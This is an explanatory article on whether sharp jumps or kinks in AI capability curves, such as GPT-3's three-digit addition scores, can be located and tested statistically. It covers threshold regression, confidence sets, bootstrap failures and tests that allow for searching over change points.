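# Do sharp jumps in AI capability survive measurement error and model uncertainty? Estimating an unknown threshold where the slope changes

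## Jumps, kinks and smooth bends in curves of AI capability

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. For years developers improved these models largely by scaling them up, giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. Averaged over a broad range of text, prediction improves smoothly and predictably with scale. But on particular tests, small models sometimes all score about as well as random guessing, and scores climb steeply only past some size. A related claim is that progress at the frontier sped up in 2024.

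Both are claims about the shape of a curve. The evidence is test scores from a modest number of models. Each score contains some error, and the values on the horizontal axis often do too. Statisticians in other fields have long worked on this problem under names such as threshold regression, segmented regression and change-point analysis.

The best-known version of the claim about size comes from a survey of earlier results, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and describes performance as staying near random until scale reaches a critical threshold, then rising well above random. The abilities it lists range from eight-digit addition, which emerged in a model of 40 million parameters trained to write out the working, to judging whether a word has the same meaning in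 two sentences, which emerged in a model of 540 billion. Researchers have since contested the claim, mainly over whether the suddenness comes from the way tests are scored. The definition remains in use. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes it as the most used in the academic literature, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the subject with it before turning to the objections.

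### Three-digit addition

The standard example is arithmetic by GPT-3, which OpenAI built in eight sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that models below 6 billion parameters add three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model manages 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. It calls the result a "hockey stick" graph. The data come from the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Each prompt contained fifty solved examples ("few-shot" prompting), and the model had to produce the exact sum. All eight models were tested on the same 2,000 random problems.

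| Parameters | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 3 |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 9 |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 11 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 15 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 18 |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 168 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 1,608 |

So the familiar figures of 1%, 8% and 80% are correct, except that the model called "6B" in later accounts has 6.7 billion parameters. Chance in which problems were drawn does not explain the rise either. With 2,000 problems and a true success rate p, the standard error of the accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/2,000), or 0.2 percentage points for the 6.7-billion model, 0.6 for the 13-billion model and 0.9 for the largest. The scores at these three sizes are reliable, but nobody observed how accuracy changes between them. In particular, there is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

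### Four shapes

Regression finds the curve of a given type that passes closest to the data. The vertical gap between a recorded value and the curve is a *residual*. The usual rule, least squares, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

Model sizes span several orders of magnitude, so analysts nearly always plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the size by the same factor. The choice of axis can change the shape of the curve. Accuracy on three-digit addition rises by 26 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and by 64 points per tenfold increase between the 13- and 175-billion-parameter models, so the curve steepens on a logarithmic axis. Per billion parameters, the rates are 1.2 points and 0.44 points, so the curve flattens on a linear axis. Changing the axis in this way can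 make a gradual bend appear or disappear, but a gap or sharp corner remains, because stretching an axis smoothly cannot close a gap or round off a corner.

Four equations cover most of what people mean when they say a capability "takes off". Here x is the logarithm of scale, y is performance and ψ (psi) is the *threshold*, the unknown value of x at which the relation between x and y changes.

- Straight line: y = a + bx + error
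- Hinge: y = a + bx + d·max(0, x − ψ) + error
- Jump: y = a + bx + c·I(x > ψ) + error, where I is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise
- Smooth bend: the same as the hinge, except that between ψ − δ and ψ + δ the hinge term becomes d(x − ψ + δ)²/(4δ)

The hinge consists of two straight lines that meet at the threshold in a corner, called a *kink*. Its slope is b before the threshold and b + d after it. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *chngpt*, a paper on software for fitting such models, use "hinge" only when the first line is flat and call the general case "segmented". A *jump* is a gap of height c in the level of the curve, here with the same slope on both sides. Fong and colleagues also fit a combined model, in which level and slope both change at the threshold.

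Statisticians call a smooth bend a "bent cable" when it replaces the corner with a piece of a parabola, of half-width δ. As δ shrinks to zero the bend becomes a kink, and in practice a very tight bend and a true kink look the same. *Change point models for cognitive tests using semi-parametric maximum likelihood* (van den Hout, Muniz-Terrera and Matthews, 2013) describes the bent cable alongside other smooth curves in a study of how old people's mental test scores decline before death. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) applies a similar curve to AI, with segments that are nearly straight when both axes are logarithmic and breaks between them that can be gentle or very sharp.

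The shapes give different forecasts for models just larger than the largest in the data. A straight line continues at the old rate, while a hinge continues at the new, steeper rate. After a jump, progress returns to its earlier rate. A smooth bend may still be steepening, in which case the next model gains more than the last rate of improvement suggests.

### What three points can settle

Later accounts usually quote only the last three sizes. Fitting the four shapes to those three points gives the following results. The test cases are 50 billion parameters, which is inside the gap, and 350 billion, which is beyond the data.

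| Shape | Largest residual | Accuracy at 50 billion | Accuracy at 350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 points | 48% | 97% |
| Hinge, flat up to a kink at 9.9 billion | 0 | 46% | 100% |
| Hinge, kink at 100 billion | 0 | 24% | 141% |
| Jump at 30 billion | 0 | 66% | 88% |
| Jump at 100 billion | 0 | 24% | 88% |
| Smooth bend (one parabola throughout) | 0 | 37% | 111% |

Five of the six curves pass exactly through the data. This is unsurprising, since there are only three observations and the hinge and the jump each have four unknowns. The hinge fits perfectly with its kink anywhere between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The straight line comes within about 5 points of every observation, although it puts the 6.7-billion model at −3%. Accuracy cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so none of these curves should be extended very far. The curves' predictions differ by more than 40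 points for a 50-billion model, a size OpenAI did not include in the family.

The five smaller models constrain only the left side of the curve. A straight line through all eight sizes misses the largest model by 28 points, so a single line does not fit on these axes. If the curve is two straight lines that meet, the kink has to lie near 10 billion parameters, because a later kink no longer fits the 13-billion model well. But whether the curve has that shape is in dispute, and more small models cannot settle it. Van den Hout and colleagues note that the width of the bend is hard to identify when data near the change point are sparse. Fong and colleagues call deciding whether a jump occurs "especially challenging", and add that a model with a jump can be a useful approximation even when the real process is continuous but changes fast. A good fit for a jump is therefore weak evidence that the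 curve is actually discontinuous.

### What goes on the axes

The horizontal variable is the *scale measure* and the vertical variable is the *performance measure*. Analysts use several of each, and they differ in how much error they introduce.

| Measure | Axis | Exact or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, amount of training text | Scale | Exact counts, where the developer publishes them |
| Training compute | Scale | Often an outside estimate |
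| Training loss, or perplexity on a standard text | Scale | Exact for a given text; hard to compare across model families |
| Release date | Scale | Exact, but many things change along with the date |
| General capability index | Either | Statistical estimate |
| Accuracy | Performance | Exact count on the test; an estimate of the true success rate |
| Log-probability of the right answer | Performance | Exact for each question; an average over a sample of questions |
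| Time horizon | Performance | Statistical estimate |

Loss and perplexity measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it registers progress even while the model's answers are still wrong. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

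Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is often an estimate. When developers do not report it, the research group Epoch AI may calculate it from the type of chip, the number format and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, and some of these inputs are guesses. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single ability score for each AI model, is always an estimate. A report of November 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, moved the index to a new statistical model, and such a change can shift an AI model's score without anyone testing it again.

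Measurement error is best understood for accuracy. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for scores on one reasoning test with 1,500 questions, which is enough to make a flat line seem to have started rising.

A measure of scale can be exact and still be the wrong variable. Wei and colleagues conceded that no single measure captures all of scale, and gave the example of two DeepMind models. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train. The two models can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold in parameter count even though a threshold in training compute would not separate them.

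### Existence, location and forecast

Arguments about emergence tend to conflate three separate questions: whether a curve has a threshold, where the threshold lies, and whether anyone could have forecast it.

The addition scores show a bend but do not establish what type of bend it is. Some bending is unavoidable because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If accuracy rises from one limit to the other as model size increases, the curve must level off at both ends, with or without a threshold.

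The scale at which an ability is recorded as emerging depends on which models were trained and how they were prompted, as well as on the ability itself. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters and four- to five-digit addition at 175 billion. For the longer sums, the change could have come anywhere in the thirteenfold gap between those two model sizes. For three-digit sums, the result also depends on the prompt. With no solved examples in the prompt, the 13-billion model scores 1.4% and the 175-billion model 34.2%, so the threshold would probably have been listed as 175 billion. Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always emerges at the same scale. They pointed to 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM beat random guessing with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

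Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" only if extrapolation from smaller models would not have revealed it. Three-digit addition meets that condition when the extrapolation uses the simplest method, a straight line. Fitted to the six smallest models, the line predicts 1.0% at 13 billion parameters and 1.5% at 175 billion. If the curve has a kink, no better method was available. As long as every model lies below ψ, the term d·max(0, x − ψ) in the hinge equation equals zero for all of them, so the data contain no information about either d or ψ. A wide smooth bend is easier to forecast, because its early part already curves upward inside the data. Unpredictability therefore depends on the method and the data in hand, and forecasts can miss just as badly on a curve with no threshold.

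The opposite mistake is to read a flat stretch as a ceiling. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that a flat segment can mean that improvement has ended or that it has not yet begun. The word-meaning test at the top end of Wei and colleagues' list is an example. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

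## Estimating where the slope changes

Suppose a capability curve has a kink at an unknown threshold ψ. (Testing whether it has a kink at all is a separate problem.) If ψ were known, the hinge model would be an ordinary regression with max(0, x − ψ) as one more column of numbers, and a standard formula would give the best a, b and d. There is no such formula when ψ is unknown, because ψ is inside the max function. The usual solution is to try many values of ψ and keep the one that fits best, which statisticians call profile least squares.

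### A grid of candidate thresholds

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a candidate value of ψ.
2. Compute max(0, x − ψ) for every model and fit the lines by ordinary least squares.
3. Record the residual sum of squares (RSS).
4. Repeat for each candidate on a grid that leaves out both ends of the scale.
5. Keep the candidate with the smallest RSS, along with the lines fitted there.

An example with six models can be worked by hand. The models are at x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and score 0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 2.1 and 2.9 in arbitrary units. Assume that performance is flat at zero before the threshold ψ, so that y = β·max(0, x − ψ) + error and only β and ψ are unknown. At ψ = 3, the values of max(0, x − ψ) are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The sum of their products with the scores is 13.8 and the sum of their squares is 14, so the least-squares slope is 13.8/14, or 0.99.

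| Candidate ψ | Best slope β | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3.5 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.21 |

The estimate on this grid is 3. A finer grid, with steps of 0.01, gives 2.94, with an RSS of 0.082. The best-fitting slope rises with ψ because a line that starts climbing later must climb more steeply to reach the same scores. An analyst who places the threshold too late will therefore tend to overstate the rate of progress after it.

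The grid leaves out the ends because a threshold there has too few observations on one side to fit a line. In the full hinge model, where the line before the threshold has its own level and slope, the best threshold moves to 2.63 and the RSS falls to 0.032. But any candidate between 1 and 2 has only one observation to its left. A line can pass through a single point at any slope, so the RSS is 0.288 for all of these candidates and the fit can't distinguish between them. In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2015) kept at least 5% of the sample, about 11 of 218 observations, beyond each end of the grid. With 20 models, 5% is a single model, so the grid has to stop further in.

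Grid searches become slow when a curve has several thresholds, because the number of combinations multiplies. *segmented* (2024), a widely used R package, instead uses an iterative method that Muggeo published in 2003. Zhong, Wan and Zhang (2021) describe a version of it in *Estimation and Inference for Multi-Kink Quantile Regression*. The method starts from a guess at ψ and fits the line beyond it without requiring it to meet the first line at ψ. It then moves the guess to the point where the two lines would meet, and repeats these steps until the guess stops moving.

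In the six-model example with the flat start, the method moves from a first guess of 2.5 to 2.94 in one step and stays there. From a first guess of 3.5, it settles at 3.03, although 2.94 fits slightly better. The RSS has a small hump at x = 3, where an observation changes sides, and the method cannot cross it. The difference is trivial here, but Zhong and colleagues warn that poor starting values can leave the method stuck at an inferior solution. They suggest refitting on randomly resampled data, using the result as a new starting point, and keeping it if it improves the fit to the original data. An earlier manual for the R package, *segmented* (2022), describes the same kind of restart. For a single threshold and a few dozen models, a fine grid search is quick and avoids the problem.

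### Thresholds that fit nearly as well

In the example, ψ = 3 fits almost as well as 2.94, and nobody would want to rule it out. A confidence set makes this precise by collecting every candidate whose fit is close enough to the best. Hansen measures closeness with

F(ψ) = n·(RSS(ψ) − RSS_min)/RSS_min,

where n is the number of observations. F is zero at the estimate and grows as the fit worsens. For a large sample and a true kink, the analyst keeps every ψ with F below 2.71 for 90% confidence, or below 3.84 for 95%. Statisticians call this inverting a test: each candidate is a hypothesis, and the set contains the hypotheses that the test does not reject. It costs almost nothing, because the grid search has already produced every RSS.

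With six observations, the 95% rule keeps candidates with an RSS below 0.082 × (1 + 3.84/6) = 0.134, a set from 2.71 to 3.32. This set is too narrow because 3.84 assumes a large sample. A cut-off from the F distribution, which roughly allows for the small sample, raises the limit to 0.24 and widens the set to 2.52–3.51. If the first line also gets its own level and slope, the same kind of cut-off gives a set from the left edge of the data to 3.9.

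So most of the precision in this example comes from assuming that scores stay at zero until the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, but not for a benchmark where scores already rise among the smaller models.

Hansen applied the method to Reinhart and Rogoff's disputed claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes some share of GDP. He fitted a kink to US data for 1792–2009, trying 601 thresholds between 10% and 70% of GDP, and 43.8% fit best. Below that threshold growth rose slightly with debt, and above it growth fell by 0.067 percentage points for each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP. The 90% confidence interval for the threshold ran from 30.8% to 70.0%. The upper limit is also the highest threshold Hansen tried, so even 218 observations, far more than most studies of AI capability have, did not bound the threshold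 from above within the range searched.

Hansen also tested several kinds of interval for the threshold on simulated data that resembled the US series and had a known kink at 40%. Some of these intervals use the bootstrap, which generates many artificial datasets from the original and re-estimates the threshold on each. A 90% interval should contain the true threshold in 90% of simulations.

| Method for a 90% interval | How often it contained the true threshold |
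|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.645 standard errors | 67–75% |
| Bootstrap, percentile | 91–99% |
| Bootstrap, inverse percentile | 33–81% |
| Inverted test, standard cut-off | 84–90% |
| Inverted test, bootstrap cut-off | 87–91% |

The ranges cover slope changes from very small to large. The "estimate plus or minus" interval does badly because it relies on the RSS rising symmetrically from its minimum, like a parabola. The actual RSS profile is often lopsided, and an interval built by inverting a test follows that shape. Hansen recommends inverting the test with a bootstrap cut-off.

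### Why a kink is harder to locate than a jump

The benefit of more data depends on the shape of the curve and on what the analyst assumes about it. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (Hidalgo, Lee and Seo, 2019) examines the case where the analyst does not know whether the curve has a kink or a jump. Together with earlier work, its results give three rates at which the error in the estimated threshold shrinks as the sample grows.

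| True shape | Lines that the analyst fits | Error proportional to | Reduction in error from 20 to 200 models | Models needed to halve the error at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Free to have a gap | 1/n | 10 times | 40 |
| Kink | Forced to meet | 1/√n | 3.2 times | 80 |
| Kink | Free to have a gap | 1/∛n | 2.2 times | 160 |

Suppose we can use data from 20 AI models to locate a threshold in training compute to within a factor of 10 either way. With 200 models, the uncertainty would shrink to a factor of about 1.3 for a jump, 2.1 for a kink fitted as a kink, and 2.9 for a kink fitted with a jump allowed. These figures show how much each method improves as the sample grows. They do not show which method is most accurate at 20 models, because that depends on the noise and the size of the change. The figures come from large-sample theory, so they are only a rough guide for a sample as small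 as 20.

The rates follow from how much the fit suffers when the threshold is wrong by a small distance g.

- **A jump.** Observations between the true and the wrong threshold end up on the wrong side of the gap, and each misses by its full height. There are about n·g of them, so the RSS rises in proportion to n·g.
- **A kink, with lines that must meet.** Moving the corner by g shifts the second line up or down by an amount proportional to g. Every observation beyond the threshold then fits slightly worse. Squaring the misses makes the RSS rise in proportion to n·g².
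- **A kink, with a gap allowed.** The second line can stay on its true course, and a tiny gap opens at the wrong threshold. Only the n·g observations in between are on the wrong line, and they miss by no more than a multiple of g. The RSS rises in proportion to n·g³.

Random noise hides any rise in the RSS that is small compared with the noise variance. The threshold can therefore be distinguished only when n·g, n·g² or n·g³ is large enough, which happens at g proportional to 1/n, 1/√n or 1/∛n respectively. If g is 0.1, the three rises in the RSS per observation are in the proportions 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

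In most regressions, leaving out a true restriction makes the estimate somewhat less precise but does not change how quickly it improves with more data. Here it also slows that improvement to a cube-root rate. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing Continuity* that if the type of threshold is unknown, no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than 1/∛n.

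Their formula also gives a minimum for that error. If models are spread evenly over the range of scale, and the noise has a standard deviation half the extra gain that the steeper slope would produce across the whole range, no method can guarantee an average error below about 8% of the range with 20 models, or 4% with 200. If the range covers six orders of magnitude of compute, an 8% error is a factor of about three in compute.

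Jumps are easy to locate only if they are large relative to the noise. Yu and Phillips (2021), in *Calibrating the Confidence Intervals in Threshold Regression*, simulated jumps of several sizes and built 90% intervals by inverting a test. The table shows their average width as a share of the range searched.

| Height of the jump | 50 observations | 100 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
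| No threshold at all | 84% | 83% | 81% |
| Half the noise (standard deviation) | 79% | 72% | 27% |
| Equal to the noise | 62% | 39% | 2% |
| Twice the noise | 21% | 5% | 0.5% |

When the jump was half the size of the noise, the procedure ruled out only about a fifth of the range with 50 observations. In the top row, where the data had no threshold, it still excluded a sixth of the range or more on average, so an interval narrower than the grid is not evidence that a threshold exists.

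Yu and Phillips also found that the accepted thresholds often form several separate pieces. With 50 observations and a jump half the size of the noise, those pieces contained the true threshold 78% of the time instead of 90%. Filling the gaps between them raised this to 89%.

A change can also be large enough to give good evidence of a threshold but too small to give a useful estimate of its position. Chen (2026), in *Threshold Regression with a Nearly Integrated Threshold Variable*, proposes a test for such cases when the horizontal variable drifts slowly over time, as a country's debt ratio does.

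### Where the ordinary bootstrap fails

In the simplest bootstrap, the analyst draws observations at random, with replacement, from the real data to make a new dataset of the same size, then re-estimates the quantity of interest. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the estimates as the measure of uncertainty. This works well for averages and ordinary regression slopes, but it can be unreliable for the location of a jump and for the height of a fitted curve near a kink.

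Seijo and Sen (2011), in *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap*, studied how to estimate the location of a jump. The estimate depends heavily on the few observations closest to the jump. Resampling repeats some of these and drops others, but it never produces an observation at a new position, so it cannot reproduce the random variation in where observations fall. Seijo and Sen give strong theoretical and simulation evidence that the usual bootstrap fails here however large the sample, and that resampling the residuals fails too.

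GPT-3's addition scores are an extreme case of the problem. Resampling them cannot add data for model sizes between the two largest models, where a jump could occur.

Seijo and Sen proved that drawing new x values from a smooth estimate of their distribution solves the problem. But this treats the x values as random draws from a continuous range, which is doubtful when a developer chose the eight model sizes in a family. Drawing smaller resamples also works in theory, but the intervals depend on the resample size, and there is no satisfactory rule for choosing it.

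Estimating the height of the curve poses a different problem. A hinge that is flat at zero and then rises with slope 1 has a true height of zero at the threshold. The fitted height at that point is zero if the estimated threshold is too high and positive if it is too low, so the errors in height cannot cancel. With the slope known and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the estimated threshold, the fitted height there is 0.12 too high on average.

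The height of the curve at a fixed x is not differentiable in the threshold ψ when ψ = x, because moving ψ left changes the height differently from moving it right. Hansen showed that, as a result, in large samples the fitted height at the kink does not follow a normal distribution, although the estimates of the threshold and slopes do.

Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved that this also makes the standard bootstrap fail. When the underlying estimates are approximately normal, the bootstrap works for a function of them only if the function is fully differentiable at the true values. The simplest example of failure is the absolute value of an average whose true value is zero. Resampled averages scatter around the sample's average instead of around zero, so taking absolute values folds their distribution away from its center.

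In Hansen's simulations, conventional 90% intervals for the curve's height at the kink contained the true value only about 77% of the time, and ordinary bootstrap intervals did similarly. Hansen instead uses the bootstrap only to estimate the errors in the threshold and slopes, then shifts the threshold a small step in the direction of each error and measures how far the curve moves. Larger steps give wider intervals, and Hansen found no step size that suited every case. For the US data, the intervals were wide enough that growth could have been flat or falling as debt rose.

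Hidalgo and colleagues build a confidence set for the threshold by combining the bootstrap with test inversion. For each candidate threshold, the analyst creates artificial datasets in which that candidate is the true threshold. Each dataset adds the real residuals to the fitted values, after multiplying each residual by a random number with mean zero and variance one. Refitting the model to many such datasets shows how much worse the true threshold typically fits than the best-fitting one. The candidate stays in the confidence set if the gap between its fit and the best fit in the real data is no larger than that.

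This version is valid for both kinks and modest jumps, so the analyst does not need to know which the curve has. The proof treats a modest jump as one that shrinks as the sample grows, and it does not cover a large jump of fixed size. In simulations of a kink in the middle of the data, the 90% confidence sets contained the true threshold 77% of the time with 100 observations, 85% with 250 and 81% with 500. Analysts with only a few dozen AI models will probably get intervals that are too narrow, even with this method.

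### Telling a kink from a jump

Since forcing the lines to meet improves the rate from 1/∛n to 1/√n, it would help to know whether the curve is continuous. Hansen called testing this a difficult problem and knew of no solution. The 2022 paper by Hidalgo and colleagues supplies one:

1. Fit two lines that must meet, and record the RSS.
2. Fit two lines with a gap allowed, and record the RSS again.
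3. Compute T = n·(RSS with meeting lines − RSS with a gap allowed)/(RSS with a gap allowed).
4. Create artificial data from the fitted kink, using residuals multiplied by random numbers as before, and compute T for each artificial dataset.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger T than the real one.

In the six-model example, T is zero. The best pair of unconnected lines crosses at 2.63, between the second and third observations, so allowing a gap does not improve the fit.

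For the US debt data, the test rejects a kink at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.029. When the two lines were allowed to have a gap between them at the threshold, the estimated threshold from the same 218 observations fell from Hansen's 43.8% of GDP to 17.2%. The 90% confidence set for the new estimate runs from 10.8% to 38.6%, which excludes Hansen's estimate.

Even the second answer may be wrong, because in the 2019 paper Hidalgo and colleagues found signs of further thresholds on both sides of 17.2% and concluded that the US data need a model with several. For Sweden, the continuity test gave a p-value of 0.091. The estimated threshold was 15.5% in a model with a kink and 21.3% in a model with a jump. The 95% confidence set for the jump model's threshold began at 15.3% and had no upper limit.

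The test needs a lot of data. In simulations with 100 observations and a 5% significance level, it detected a jump as large as the noise near the threshold only 19% of the time, and a jump twice that size 89% of the time. With 20 models, failing to reject continuity is therefore very weak evidence that there is no jump.

Analysts of AI capability will often have to use what they know about the models to justify choosing a curve with a gap or one without. A change of training method between two releases could produce a gap, while adding compute to an unchanged method gives less reason to expect one. Where neither argument is convincing, analysts can at least fit both curves and see how far the estimated threshold moves.

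## Testing whether the slope changes at all

A grid search always produces a threshold, even when the scores scatter around a straight line, because some candidate ψ will reduce the residuals more than the others. Determining whether the slope changes at all requires a separate test, and the usual one gives too many false positives.

### Why the ordinary tables fail

The obvious test compares a straight line with a hinge. Hansen measures the improvement in fit with

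T = n·(RSS of the line − RSS of the hinge)/RSS of the hinge.

If the analyst fixes ψ before seeing the data, the hinge adds one free parameter to the line, the change of slope d. When d is zero and the sample is large, T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 5% of the time.

This result requires every parameter to have a true value that the data could reveal. In the hinge model, ψ appears only in the term d·max(0, x − ψ). If d is zero, the term disappears and every value of ψ gives the same straight line, so no amount of data can favor one value over another. Statisticians call ψ a nuisance parameter that is unidentified under the null hypothesis. Robert Davies showed how to test in this situation in papers from 1977 and 1987. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the results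 to linear regressions in which the size of the noise is unknown.

When the analyst searches for ψ, T becomes the largest of many statistics, one for each candidate value of ψ. Each statistic has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 by luck, so the largest has a higher chance. How much higher depends on how strongly the statistics are correlated. If models are evenly spaced along the scale, the estimated slope changes for kinks 30% and 50% of the way along have a correlation of 0.84, so testing the second adds little to the chance of a false positive. For jumps at the same two points in an otherwise flat curve, the correlation is only 0.65, so testing the second adds more.

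Davies's method turns this into an upper limit on the p-value. For a kink, evenly spaced models and a search that leaves out 15% of the scale at each end, the limit in large samples is

P(χ² > T) + 0.96·e^(−T/2),

where the first term is the ordinary chi-squared p-value. At T = 3.84 it equals 0.19, so a test that supposedly has a 5% false-positive rate may have one of up to 19%. To bring the rate back to 5%, the cut-off has to rise to about 6.4.

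Searching for the break date can inflate the false positive rate far more than this. *Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) examined the claim that the trend in US output broke at some point after the Second World War. It used 158 quarters of data and computed an F statistic for a change in the level or slope of the trend at each date. In 1,000 simulated series with an unbroken trend, the largest F exceeded the standard 5% cut-off of 3.1 98% of the time. The correct cut-off for the search was 10.2. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, at the start of 1950. Its p-value was 0.003 by the standard test, but more than 0.40 after accounting for the search.

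Searching was not the only reason the cut-off rose. Output depends on its own recent values, which raised the cut-off to about 5.5 even for a single date fixed in the middle of the sample. The cut-off also depends on the process assumed for output. When Christiano simulated output as a series that drifts upward without returning to any trend line, the cut-off for the search rose to 12.7 and the p-value to around 0.70. An analyst who plots AI progress against release dates must also choose whether to assume that progress returns to a trend line.

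Christiano also showed that the p-value must account for an informal search for the break date. Many economists favored a break in 1973, the year of the first oil shock. A test for a break in the second quarter of 1973 gives a p-value of 0.045 if that date was fixed in advance. If the researcher chose it as the best date between 1973 and 1978, the p-value is between 0.40 and 0.60, and it is higher if the search covered the whole of the 1970s. Someone who sees a bend in a chart and then tests for a kink at that point has already searched by eye.

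### Tests that allow for the search

One remedy is to keep the largest statistic and change the table. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived the large-sample distribution of the largest statistic over all candidate dates. Andrews (2003), in a corrigendum of the same title, recomputed the critical values with more simulations. For a change in one coefficient, the 5% values are:

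| Dates searched | 5% critical value |
|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 |
| Middle 20% of the sample | 6.40 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

The first value is a simulated version of the usual critical value of 3.84. The critical value would grow without limit if the search ran all the way to the ends, which is a second reason to leave them out. According to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, which runs such tests, Andrews recommends excluding 15% at each end when there is no better information.

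These values do not carry over directly to capability curves. Andrews assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, as Hansen (2012) points out in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*. But when an analyst sorts models by scale and looks for a kink, the explanatory variable is scale itself, which rises steadily from one end of the sample to the other. This is why the cut-off for a kink in evenly spaced models was about 6.4 rather than 8.68.

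A second remedy is to average the test statistics over the candidate thresholds. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, looked for the tests with the highest average power (the chance of detecting a real change) across possible thresholds and sizes of change. Their tests use either the plain mean of the F statistics or the logarithm of the mean of e^(F/2), which gives more weight to large values.

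Suppose five candidate thresholds give F statistics of 1, 1, 9, 1 and 1 in one dataset and 5 for every candidate in another. The largest value is higher in the first dataset (9 against 5), while the mean is higher in the second (5 against 2.6). The exponential average, a compromise between the two, is 2.96 for the first dataset and 2.50 for the second. Each of these three summary statistics needs its own critical values.

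The likelihood-ratio test, which uses the largest statistic, is not optimal by this standard. But Andrews and Ploberger (1995) proved in *Admissibility of the Likelihood Ratio Test When a Nuisance Parameter is Present* that it is admissible in large samples, meaning that no other test does at least as well against every alternative and better against some. So there is no strong reason to avoid it, and it has the advantage of using the same threshold that the analyst reports.

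Muggeo, whose iterative method the R package *segmented* uses, proposed a simpler test in 2016. It averages the threshold term itself over the candidate thresholds, which leaves a single known variable, and then tests that variable's coefficient using the standard normal distribution. *Testing for a general changepoint in psychometric studies* (2024) uses this test to detect changes and to calculate the sample size a study needs.

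### A bootstrap p-value

The third remedy is to simulate the distribution for the data in hand. *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis* (Hansen, 1996) showed that the correct distribution generally depends on many unknown features of the data, so no single table can cover every case. It also showed that the distribution is easy to approximate by simulation. Hansen applied the method to a threshold effect that Potter had reported in US output growth and found that sampling variation could explain it.

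Hansen's later paper on kinks gives the procedure as an algorithm. For a capability curve it runs as follows:

1. Fit a straight line to the real scores and keep the residuals.
2. Fit the hinge with a grid search and compute T.
3. Multiply each residual by a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The products are a set of artificial scores with no change of slope.
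4. At the same values of x, fit a line and a hinge to the artificial scores, repeating the whole grid search, and compute T again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 10,000.
6. The p-value is the share of artificial values of T that are at least as large as the real one.

The search in step 4 is essential. If the analyst reused the threshold from the real data, the artificial statistics would not be inflated by a search, as the real one was. The analyst does not need to add the fitted line back to the artificial scores, because both regression models contain a line and would absorb it. Multiplying each residual in place, instead of shuffling the residuals, preserves differences in noise between observations, which is useful if some AI models took shorter tests than others.

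With 10,000 repetitions, simulation error in the p-value is at most about 0.006. In simulations with 218 observations, Hansen's test had a false-positive rate of 10.6% when the intended rate was 10%.

The bootstrap can change a conclusion drawn from Andrews's table. In his lecture slides, Hansen tested a seven-coefficient equation for US output growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, with a p-value of 0.008 under large-sample theory and 0.106 under the bootstrap.

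The method assumes that errors are uncorrelated across observations. Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so their residuals may be high or low together. A run of such models at one end of the scale can look like a change of slope. The method multiplies each residual by an independent random number, which removes the correlation that produced this apparent change.

### Government debt and economic growth

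Hansen's debt example shows that the estimate and the test can lead to different conclusions. The estimated kink was at 43.8% of GDP (90% interval 30.8–70.0%), and the 90% interval for the slope above it runs from −0.178 to −0.006. The slope's interval excludes zero, so from the estimates alone a reader might conclude that high debt goes with slower growth.

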